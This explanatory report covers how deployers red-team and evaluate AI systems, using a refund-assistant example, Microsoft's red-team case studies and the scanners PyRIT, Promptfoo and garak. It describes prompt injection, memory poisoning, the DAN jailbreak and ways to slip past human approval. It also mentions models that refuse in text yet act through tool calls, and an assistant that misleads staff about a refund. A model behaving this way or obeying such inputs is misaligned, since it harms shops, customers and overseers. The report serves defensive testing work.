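# How companies red-team, test and evaluate the AI systems they deploy

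## What a company tests when it puts an AI model to work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. Its developer is the organisation that trains and releases it. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own operations, and one company can be both. Deployers rarely use a model on its own. They write standing instructions for it, connect it to their documents and software, put filters around it and choose its settings. The model and these additions make up the deployed system. Customers interact with this whole system, and the deployer has to test all of it, not only the model.

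Nobody can predict everything people will type into a deployed AI system. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Singapore government's technology agency, takes it as given that no theory can guarantee safety. It aims instead to measure roughly how easily an average or reasonably knowledgeable user can make an application misbehave.

### A refund request, step by step

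Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that answers questions from the shop's help pages and may refund up to $100 without a human's approval. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a $60 refund. The assistant is an agent because its model can call tools (functions in other software) and take several steps towards a goal. It also has input and output filters, standing instructions and a store of documents, the usual parts described in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

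The customer's message first goes through a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks or flags text, usually when a score passes a threshold. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. Classifiers and simple rules, such as length limits and lists of forbidden terms, check the message before anything reaches the refund function. The filter can fail by letting the attack through or by stopping an honest customer who is merely angry.

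The software then adds the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any user writes. A typical fault is a gap in these instructions. For example, if the prompt allows refunds within 30 days but leaves open whether the count starts at purchase or at delivery, the model could give either answer while following the prompt. Even small changes to a system prompt, or to its length, made a model less safe in earlier experiments cited by Goh and colleagues.

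Next, a search component picks passages from the help pages and adds them to the model's input, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search may return last year's policy, the policy for another product, or a passage that an attacker planted. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection, and it is indirect when the model reads it in a document, email or web page.

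Even harmless documents may make a model's answers less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that a large share of the answers that were unsafe without retrieval stayed unsafe with it, and that new unsafe answers appeared. The cause is disputed. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) sets out competing explanations: the retrieved documents may themselves be unsafe, or the longer input may make the model's safety training less effective. Some models that look safe may simply be poor at using the retrieved documents.

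The model now responds to the whole bundle. Even if every document is correct, it can invent a rule or misread a date, and it may do so on one run but not the next. To issue the refund, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the refund function, the order and the amount, and ordinary software then executes the request. The model may name the wrong order, or it may have skipped the identity check.

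A model can also refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found cases of this in all of them. Under system prompts that stressed safety, 219 cases remained. That count shows that the problem occurs, but not how often a given company would see it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, comes closer to a rate. It found that in some cases a model carried out as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. A tester who reads only the assistant's replies would miss these tool calls.

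Some deployers therefore check a tool call before it runs. OpenAI suggests rating each tool's risk by whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake. It also suggests pausing the agent for further checks before it uses a high-risk tool.

A last guardrail screens the reply, for instance for personal data, and the customer reads that the refund is on its way, though it may not be. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the trace (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). In the shop's case, the outcome is an entry in the payments database. The surrounding application can also have faults. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) includes screens that hide the system's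 uncertainty from the user and logs that omit what an investigator would later need.

The developer has already tested the model, and IMDA counts the results among the evidence on how likely each risk is. Those results are not enough for the shop, because the developer did not test the shop's prompt, help pages, refund function and filters, each of which can change what the system does. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the deployer chooses, can also change it. Goh and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on benign examples weakened a model's safeguards. The deployer's standard for an acceptable answer also differs. In their illustration, a company wants its refund chatbot to avoid the subject of self-harm altogether, for liability reasons. A general safety classifier would pass a kind and harmless answer on the subject, but the company would consider it a fault.

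### Five kinds of misaligned output

A misaligned output is an answer or action that departs from what the deployer intends, whatever the cause. The shop's assistant could produce five kinds.

| Kind | Example | What a tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported answer | The assistant promises a 60-day return period; the policy gives 30 | The company's documents |
| Breach of company rules | It gives medical advice about a burn from the kettle | The written rules for the assistant |
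| Leaked data | It recites another customer's address | The data this customer may see |
| Unauthorised action | It refunds $400, or pays without an identity check | Permissions, limits and the payments database |
| Deception or sabotage by the model itself | It pays a refund and misleads staff about having done so | The full trace, and behaviour across many situations |

Published lists group risks differently. IMDA's list has five entries, and three of them (inaccuracy, undesirable content and data leakage) correspond closely to the first three rows of the table. Its entry on biased decisions would fall under company rules, where the shop forbids treating similar customers differently. The remaining entry, vulnerability to adversarial prompts, describes a way of causing bad outputs, which can belong to any row.

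OWASP (2026), a community project that ranks security risks, published its latest list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and "excessive agency", which means more power to act than the task requires. OWASP (2025) lists the risks for agents separately, including hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges.

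The fifth kind, deception, differs from the others because it depends on why the model produced a false report. A tester can recognise an excessive refund by looking in a database. But if the assistant tells staff that it refused a refund it actually paid, the reason might be a payment function that returned an error after the money had gone.

### The output and its cause

A tester usually sees the output and has to infer the cause. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* traces improper refunds to hallucination (the model made something up), misunderstanding and ambiguous requests. An injected instruction, an outdated help page or a bug in the refund software could also have produced the $400 refund. Leaks also have more than one possible cause. OpenAI warns that a model can send out more private data than anyone intended, even with no attacker involved.

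Another possible cause is a misaligned model, meaning one with a lasting tendency to pursue aims that its developer or deployer does not want. Neither correct nor incorrect output is enough to establish whether a model is misaligned. A model without this tendency will still issue wrong refunds if the help page is wrong, and a misaligned model may serve customers without error as long as its aims happen to agree with the shop's instructions.

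To trace an output to its cause, testers have to examine the parts of the system. IMDA calls this component testing, as opposed to output testing, which treats the application as a closed box. Testers run one part in isolation, or remove a part and observe what changes. If the $400 refund disappears when they replace the retrieved page with the current policy, the fault was probably in retrieval. Component testing can also reveal faults behind correct answers, such as when the assistant gives the right return period even though the search found irrelevant pages.

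Swapping parts is less useful for showing that a model is misaligned. To conclude that, testers need to see the same unwanted aim across many different tasks, after ruling out the prompt, the documents and the tools as causes. Few companies could gather such evidence, but for many purposes they can act without it. A $100 limit inside the payment software stops the $400 refund whether the model was confused, hijacked or misaligned. The cause matters more for narrower fixes, because correcting a help page doesn't stop an injected instruction.

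### From a fault to a repair

Companies find, count and fix such faults in three ways. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail as an attacker might, or as an ordinary user might by accident. Testers do this by hand or with software such as Promptfoo. Output evaluation means scoring the system's answers or actions against a stated standard. OpenAI's *Red teaming* distinguishes the two by purpose, with evaluation measuring whether the system does what its makers intended and red-teaming probing it with hostile or unexpected inputs. Parameter tuning means changing the system's settings, such as the system prompt or a filter's threshold, or fine-tuning the model to change its weights (the numbers that training produced).

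Anthropic outlines an evaluation for this kind of assistant in which a frustrated test customer wants a refund. Code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and the trace for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria, assesses whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the result clearly and based its reply on the policy. Code suits checks with a definite answer, while the judge is less reliable on the rest. IMDA warns that such judges can give inconsistent verdicts across runs and favour longer answers, and Goh and colleagues advise companies to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones before trusting its scores.

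The activities form a cycle: find a fault, measure its rate, change something, retest, and watch live use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a red-teamer at the shop claims to be a store manager and obtains a refund after the deadline. One success shows that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs. The team writes 40 versions of the claim, runs each five times and counts 24 improper refunds in 200 attempts, an attack success rate of 12%. It rewrites the system prompt, and the count falls to two. It then reruns 200 requests from customers who are entitled to refunds, and the assistant turns away 18 of them, up from six before the change. Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not, because fixing one can worsen the other.

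Repeated runs matter because outputs vary. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends tracking pass rates over batches of tests rather than blocking a change because of a single noisy run.

Small test sets can miss rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 200 independent prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 150 failures a month in a shop with 10,000 monthly requests. IMDA estimates that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but that number of prompts looks much too low. The chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,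 where *p* is the failure rate. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 attempts give about a 63% chance, and reaching 99.99% takes around 92,000 attempts.

To test two public-facing chatbots, Goh and colleagues assembled 1,600 basic prompts, then applied attack templates to them to produce 33,600 harder ones. They score an application by the share of prompts that receive a safe response, which is one minus the attack success rate. They caution that even a perfect score does not mean zero risk. An application with a poor score can sometimes still be released, because measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely.

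After the repair, the store manager's trick stays in the test set as a regression test, which the team reruns after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. Zhou recommends running all the regression tests whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. Some of these changes, such as the developer's release of a new model version, happen without the deployer changing its own code.

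Live use reveals cases that nobody thought to test. Zhou suggests tracking user feedback, refusal rates and shifts in the kinds of question people ask. Anthropic points out that with this kind of monitoring, problems reach users before the company learns of them, and live conversations have no reference answers to check against. Complaints still make good test material, and Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures enough to start an evaluation.

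## Microsoft's red team and its tests of more than 100 products

The Microsoft AI Red Team, a permanent group, has tested AI systems since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods. By October 2024 the team had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Some were models that customers use through a cloud service. Others were applications with a model inside, including copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. Microsoft therefore tests partly as a developer and partly as a deployer.

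The red team looks for faults and leaves the repairs to the people who build the product. Microsoft's Phi-3 language models went through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect such rounds to make a system unbreakable. According to theoretical work they cite, a long enough prompt can draw out any output that a model has some chance of producing. They aim to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

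### Starting from the harm

The team records each fault under five headings. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate, such as a criminal or an ordinary user. Tactics and techniques describe how the actor proceeds. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gathering information, and a technique is a method, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the resulting harm, such as stolen data or abusive text.

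The testers start with impact, the last item in this scheme. They ask what harm the product could do where people will use it, then work back to the ways someone could cause that harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that this ties the findings to real risks, because an attack can succeed without doing much harm. One customer might use a model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patient records, where a wrong answer is far more dangerous.

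The model's capabilities narrow the search further. Some attacks disguise a request in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Larger models can often read the string, but small models may not, so testing one with encoded requests would probably waste time.

With this approach, testers can work back only from harms that someone has thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that anticipating harms is often hard, and the team later found failures it had not foreseen when it tested agents.

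The red team's worked example is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. One harm is that the user clicks on a malicious link and installs malware or gives away data. The testers work back from that harm to find ways such a link could end up in a summary. A scammer could send an email containing hidden instructions that tell the assistant to include the link. In the team's scheme, the assistant is the system, the scammer is the actor and indirect prompt injection is the technique. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on what the link leads to.

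Filtering incoming emails and training the model to rank its instructions by priority both reduce the risk, but Microsoft's red team believes neither removes it. The team advises assuming that a model that reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been given. The email assistant's deployer should therefore also limit the harm a bad summary can cause, for instance by removing links.

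The red team later measured a related attack, described in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. They built a test email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could store notes and look them up later. A single email planted a false standing instruction in its memory to forward messages about the company's code to an outsider. The assistant forwarded four of ten later emails about code. In the other six cases, it had not consulted its memory before replying.

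The researchers then changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before answering, as a deployer might well do to get better-informed replies. The attack's success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a routine check would have missed the problem. Ten emails are too few to measure the rate precisely, since four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The explanation has stronger support than the measured rate, because the attack's earlier failures and its later rise in success both depended on whether the assistant searched its memory.

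### Three faults of different kinds

Three of the paper's five case studies do not involve tricking a language model. In one, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing distressed users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental-health advice or spoke of harming themselves. Such users have no hostile intent, and the chatbot's replies could harm their wellbeing. A filter that looks for signs of an attack would not help, because a sincere person might write the same messages.

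Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user than when an attacker extracts it. They also criticise most safety research for assuming an attacker and neglecting accidents. The team is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for deciding which replies are acceptable. These guidelines give examples of good and risky behaviour and rank the possible harms by severity. The case study explains how to look for bad replies but does not give a count of them.

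Another operation tested an image generator for gender bias. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They needed the repetition because a picture of a female secretary with a male boss is evidence of bias only if the generator draws that pair nearly every time.

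Fifty images are enough to reveal a large gender imbalance but not a small one. If half of them show a female secretary, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points would take nearly 400 images. The testers also need a standard, because a company might want an even split or the proportions in the actual workforce, and the same 50 images could meet one standard and fail the other. The paper prints four of the images but doesn't report the tally.

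In the third case, the testers scanned the services behind an application that used generative AI to process videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The old version had a well-known kind of flaw, server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a company's server send requests for them. Someone who uploaded a malicious video file could potentially have reached internal resources and gained extra privileges. Developers updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access.

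An attacker could exploit this flaw without deceiving the model, and no number of test prompts would have exposed it. It was also easier to deal with than the other two faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain a traditional software flaw and judge how serious it is. But when a prompt produces a harmful answer, they may not know how often it would do so again, why it worked, or whether everyone would call the answer harmful.

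Attackers can also combine weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it. In one operation, the red team used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had. It then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote these injections by hand. In their experience, simple methods often work as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to optimise a prompt, and sometimes work better. Those attacks usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide.

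The team chose its case studies to illustrate lessons. These three are good evidence that such faults occur in real systems, but they do not show how common the faults were among the 100 products. The team does not name the products involved, so an outsider could not repeat the tests.

### Red-teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can run it on several models, or on successive versions of one model, and compare the results. That makes it useful for choosing a model, but it covers only harms that its writers had already defined.

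Red-teaming can examine risks that are not on a predefined list. When newer models seemed more persuasive than existing chatbots, Microsoft's team tested whether a criminal could use one to automate scams, a risk that a benchmark of offensive text would not have covered. The testers jailbroke a model into accepting the task, then connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so that it could talk with a victim. The demonstration worked, but it did not measure how many people would fall for the scam.

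Microsoft's red team adapts its tests to a particular product, while other teams run the safety benchmarks. A harm that red-teamers discover can become a new benchmark. Benchmark scores can be compared across models because every model faces the same prompts. The number of faults in a red-team report, however, depends partly on how long the testers worked and what they chose to try, so a product with three known faults is not necessarily safer than one with ten.

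### PyRIT, the team's software

As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it developed PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, from a collection of one-off scripts and released it as open-source software. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, report that the team had used it in more than 100 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues count over 80 operations by the same month, covering more than 100 products. The first figure may be a count of products, but neither paper explains the difference.

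A PyRIT test of the shop's refund assistant would start with seed prompts, which are the basic requests the testers want to try, such as a request for a refund after the deadline. A converter then translates, rephrases or encodes the text, or places it in an image. Testers can apply several converters in a row. PyRIT sends the result to the target, which is usually a model or an application but can also be a document store that the assistant will read later. The software keeps both the original and the converted prompt so the testers can see which version worked.

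A scorer then decides whether the attack succeeded. It may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or an LLM judge, and it can return true or false, a category or a number on a scale. A single-turn test ends there. In a multi-turn test, a second language model acts as the attacker, reading the assistant's replies and writing new messages until it reaches its goal or runs out of turns. One such strategy, Crescendo, begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. The 2024 paper called the component that coordinates these steps an "orchestrator", and Microsoft now calls it an "attack".

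Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated the multi-turn method on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password and each of ten levels adds defences. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four levels. The attacker could learn from its failed attempts, while Gandalf did not remember earlier messages. The result shows that the method works, but Gandalf is designed to be beaten, so it is a poor guide to how PyRIT would perform against a well-defended product.

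Automation also lets the team repeat a prompt many times and estimate how often it succeeds. Automation doesn't replace the testers, though. According to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a person can edit an attack prompt before PyRIT sends it and can decide the final score.

The team most often needs people for the final scoring. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, LLM judges do well on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, neither the red-teamers nor an LLM could assess the risk of a reply, so the team brought in specialists. The discussion of Air Canada's chatbot covers how a company can check an LLM judge against human verdicts.

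Language and culture also complicate testing. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' later training stage was only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. The team left open whether this holds for languages with less training text, and noted that the definition of harm may differ between countries. Testers also make emotional judgements, such as how a lonely or frightened person would take a reply, and may read a great deal of disturbing material in the process. The team therefore recommends that red teams offer mental-health support and let people step away.

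Few companies could assemble such a team. The 2025 paper has 26 authors, and the team can get help from Microsoft's researchers and its Office of Responsible AI. A small deployer can copy the five headings in an afternoon and install PyRIT for free, but it would have to hire a doctor or a security specialist to judge the answers.

### A year of tests on agents

Agents give a red team more to test because they act on what they read. In April 2025, Bryan and colleagues published Microsoft's first list of agent failures, with 27 entries drawn from the company's own tests and interviews with outside practitioners. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the list separates security failures, such as loss of confidential data, from safety failures, such as worse service for some users. It also separates failures unique to agents from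 older ones that agents make more likely or more serious.

That list was partly a forecast. Microsoft revised it in June 2026, after 12 months of tests on deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven types of failure. The shop examples in the table are invented.

| New failure type | What happens | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | A delivery-tracking plugin tells the assistant to approve more refunds |
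| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's aim | The assistant starts to maximise customer ratings instead of checking claims |
| Trust escalation between agents | One agent claims a role or permission it lacks, and another believes it | The chat agent tells the payment agent that it speaks for a manager |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that works through a screen follows instructions that people would not notice | An agent that processes returns obeys tiny text on a web page |
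| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session distorts later decisions | A false purchase date in the first message leads to a refund much later |
| Abuse of tool connections | A malicious tool exploits the protocol that links models to tools, or overrides trusted tools | A newly connected tool changes how the assistant uses the refund function |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for human approval | The assistant tells a customer which refunds a person must approve |

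Several of these failures come from components written in ordinary language. A plugin's description specifies when and how the model should use the plugin, so changing the description can change what the agent does without altering any code. A security scan that looks only for malicious code would miss such a change. Microsoft advises companies to keep an inventory of these descriptions, lock the version they use and watch for changes.

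Disclosure of capabilities is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot, which usually causes only embarrassment when it reveals its system prompt. From an agent, an attacker can learn which tools exist and how to reach them. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often got simply by asking.

The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other control. In the shop, a person has to approve any refund above $100. Microsoft describes three ways around such a rule. An attacker can flood the person with requests until they approve without reading. If the model triggers approval requests, the attacker can influence when it does so. An attacker can also split a harmful action into steps that each look too minor to review, such as three refunds of $90 instead of one of $270.

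The value of an approval step therefore depends on what triggers it and what the person sees. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, not the model's judgement, decide when the agent must ask, and that the request be built from the actual tool call, since a manipulated agent could describe a harmful action in harmless words. Irreversible actions should need stricter approval. The request should show each part of a combined action, though at the shop someone would also have to add up refunds across the whole conversation.

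In several operations, an outside input led to serious harm, such as stolen data, without any human action after someone had started the agent. Indirect prompt injection remained the most reliable way in. The testers often combined it with memory poisoning, the attack on the test email assistant described earlier, so that one successful injection could affect many later sessions.

Other faults appeared only across a whole session. In a contaminated session, neither the planted information nor any later step looks clearly wrong on its own, so a tester who scores each reply separately would pass them all. Detecting the fault requires tracing the planted information from where it entered the session to the decision it influenced. Microsoft found that most of the systems it tested had no monitoring of this kind. One remedy is to record where each piece of information came from and to keep retrieved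 text separate from trusted instructions.

Microsoft says that attacks bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" and that indirect injection occurred at "high frequency", but it does not give the number of attempts or systems. The ranking may partly reflect what the testers tried most often. It is a good reason for a company to test its own approval step, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely that step is to fail.

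### The Cloud Security Alliance's assessment

In the same month, the Cloud Security Alliance published *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an outside assessment that was part of a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange. It examined the software, not Microsoft's findings about its products. The assessors confirmed that PyRIT automates the main tasks well, including long adversarial conversations, scoring and record-keeping. They estimated its coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming tasks, 40% for checking the behaviour of a complete agent and 30% for reporting. These percentages appear to be expert ratings, not measurements.

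PyRIT has a low rating for complete agents because it scores what a model writes. Without extra software, it cannot observe whether the agent called a tool, changed its stored memory or used a permission it should not have had. It would therefore record a successful defence in cases like those of Cartagena and Teixeira, where a model refused in its text but made the tool call anyway.

The assessment's test plan has the same weakness. It includes 20 prompts for memory poisoning, each of which asserts a false memory in a single message, and a scorer that checks for refusals. In the attack on the email assistant, the agent itself stored the false instruction and later acted on it. A model could refuse all 20 prompts and still be vulnerable to that attack. The plan also shows results, such as 18 refusals out of 20, but these look like sample output because its next steps include running the tests.

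PyRIT also tests one target at a time, which leaves out attacks that pass from one agent to another. It does not look for network intrusions, so it would not have found the outdated video component. The assessors add that beginners may find it hard to use, and that an expert has to choose the attacks and interpret the results. Some of these gaps may have narrowed, because their report predates two major updates. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 on 4 September.

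Microsoft offers other companies a packaged version, the AI Red Teaming Agent, within Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In November 2025, Microsoft announced tests for agents that examine tool outputs as well as replies (Microsoft, 2025). The deployer confirms or edits a list of prohibited actions, and the software generates attacks based on it. The tests address part of the problem the Cloud Security Alliance identified, but they cover only certain agents hosted on Foundry and tools from Microsoft's own cloud.

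The tests use synthetic data and mock tools. Those for data leaks and prohibited actions consist of a single turn in English, so they cannot reveal faults that develop over a session. Microsoft also warns that its automated scoring can produce false positives and recommends that people review the results before changing anything.

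## Promptfoo and garak: automated attack scans

A company without its own red team can still run a scanner, a program that sends many attack prompts to an AI system and scores the replies automatically. Promptfoo and garak are two of the most popular open-source scanners. Promptfoo, which now belongs to OpenAI, generates attacks tailored to a particular application. garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, mostly sends known attacks from a library, so it can test any model or chatbot with little preparation. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit, overlaps with both but requires more scripting.

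### A Promptfoo scan of the refund assistant

To scan the online shop's support assistant, the tester first describes the application. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* calls this description the "purpose", and the software uses it to guide the attacks it generates. The shop's description should state that the assistant may refund up to $100, must check a customer's identity first and may show customers only their own orders. If the tester omits the identity check, the scan may never test it.

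The tester then picks plugins, each of which generates hostile inputs for one kind of weakness. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends several for access control. They test whether an agent respects the permissions of each role, such as customer or manager, and whether someone can trick it into reaching records or functions outside its scope. At the shop, these might be another customer's order or the function that changes prices. Promptfoo's catalogue also has plugins for excessive agency and for endorsing competitors, which is a business problem that a general safety test would not cover.

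Strategies change how the software delivers these inputs. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, a strategy may encode the text in base64, replace letters with digits, or run a conversation over several turns. The scan could ask for another customer's address directly, in encoded text, or at the end of a long, friendly chat. A setting called "basic" keeps the undisguised requests in the test. It is worth leaving on, because an assistant that reveals addresses in response to a direct request is a more urgent problem than one that can be fooled by base64.

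The software sends the finished prompts to the target. Promptfoo supports more than 30 types of target, such as a bare model, a web address that accepts messages and a page in a browser. The scanner runs on the tester's own computer, as Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains, so it can reach internal systems as well as public ones. The best target for the shop is a copy of the deployed system, because a successful attack on the live one would pay out real money. The copy would have the real prompt, help pages and filters but a dummy payments database.

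Another model, which NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) calls the "grader", decides whether each attack worked. If an attack fails, Promptfoo can use the earlier attempts to write a new one, and repeat this until an attack succeeds or it reaches the maximum number of attempts, as in PyRIT's multi-turn tests. Promptfoo's report then lists each fault's type and severity, the method of attack and suggested fixes. The shop can add the successful prompts to its regression tests.

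### A garak scan

*garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the scanner, presents it as a tool for security staff who may know little about machine learning. The current manual, garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, divides a scan into a few parts. The generator connects garak to the system under test, so it produces the replies, not the attacks. A probe contains the attack prompts for one weakness and sets how often to send them. A detector searches the replies for one kind of failure, and an evaluator turns the detector's results into passes and fails. The tester can also add a "buff", which translates or paraphrases the prompts before garak sends them.

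One of the oldest probes uses prompts that instruct the model to play DAN, a character who can "do anything now", and to mark its replies with the label "[DAN]". Suppose the shop runs this probe on the model behind its assistant and requests five replies to each prompt. garak stores every prompt with its replies, and the detector checks the replies for the label. If two of the five replies to a prompt contain it, the evaluator records two failures.

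By default, according to garak's own description, the software takes one probe at a time and looks up its recommended detectors. Only the main recommended detector runs unless the tester requests others, according to garak's October 2026 command reference. Testers can also change the number of replies per prompt and the score at which a reply counts as a hit. Two companies could therefore run the same probe on the same model and report different results.

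Nothing in the DAN test is specific to the shop, so the result is easier to compare with another model's. But the scan would not include a request for someone else's order unless the shop wrote its own probe. A small company could sensibly use garak when choosing a model and Promptfoo once it has built the application.

### Attack success rate and its denominator

Scanners usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it for *N* attempts as

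ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *E*(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ))

where *x*ᵢ is an attack prompt, *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, and *E* is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The formula makes it plain that the rate depends on the evaluator as well as the model. It also depends on what the tester counts as an attempt.

Suppose an attack on the refund assistant works in 5% of tries. The chance that it works at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester will therefore report 5% if they count individual tries, but about 40% if they allow ten tries per attack goal and count the goals achieved. With 20 tries per goal, they will report about 64%. Promptfoo's follow-up attacks stop at the first success, so their results are naturally counted by goal. Raising the attempt limit will therefore probably worsen the assistant's score even if the assistant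 has not changed.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. Against another assistant, one prompt in 20 might work every time and the other 19 might always fail. The success rate per try would also be 5%, but an attacker would gain nothing by repeating the 19 failed prompts, and anyone who found the working prompt could succeed with it every time. To distinguish the two cases, the tester has to run each prompt several times and look at each prompt's results separately.

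The two ways of counting can give very different results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attacks on Crucible, an online collection of hacking challenges run by the security company Dreadnode. Only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, but when the researchers counted each user's work on each challenge as one case, 48.79% of cases ended in success. The lower figure is closer to the risk from a single hostile message, and the higher one to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

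The choice of prompts also affects the results. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues compared scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), running jailbreak tests on Cohere's Command R model. The reported success rate was 73% with garak and 8% with PyRIT. The tools used different prompts and evaluators, so neither number can be taken as the model's general jailbreak rate.

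### How detectors decide

The simplest detectors match words. They cost little to run, give the same verdict every time, and work well when a successful attack leaves an exact trace, such as a secret code that the tester has planted in the system prompt. They fail when the words they match don't reflect what the reply means. Brokman and colleagues found a detector that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another detector missed a successful jailbreak because it looked for a colon after the character's name and the model had left it out.

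A reply can also refuse and comply at once. In one Crucible challenge, a chatbot had to protect a hidden table in a database. After 613 failed attempts, an automated attacker misspelled the table's name and described its request as safe and permitted. The chatbot said it could not permit the request, then listed the table's contents. A detector that looks for refusal phrases would have recorded a successful defence.

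Classifiers are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as abusive and harmless. They can recognise wording that nobody put on a list, but they are less reliable on text unlike their examples. A classifier trained on abusive social media posts might flag the shop's assistant for quoting an angry customer and miss a polite offer to bend the refund rules. Most classifiers produce a score, and the tester must choose the threshold for flagging a response. A lower threshold catches more real failures but produces more false alarms.

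An LLM judge can usually tell a real refusal from a reply that merely contains the word "cannot", but it can still misapply its written criteria. In the 2024 comparison, one judge assessed a reply that refused and then gave the forbidden advice. It labelled the advice harmful but marked the attack as failed because part of the reply was a refusal. In another scanner, a model that drafted the test criteria added an unnecessary requirement that the assistant offer a way to report problems. The judge then failed a valid refusal to help hack a school's computers. Brokman and colleagues could diagnose both mistakes because those scanners prompt the judge to explain its verdicts.

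False alarms inflate the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. In an invented example, the shop runs 1,000 attacks and ten succeed. The detector catches nine of them, a sensitivity of 90%, but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 failed attacks, or about 50. The report will show 59 successes, a rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%, and roughly five in six of the reported successes will be false. A company can correct the rate if it has measured the detector's errors, as explained in the discussion of Air Canada's chatbot.

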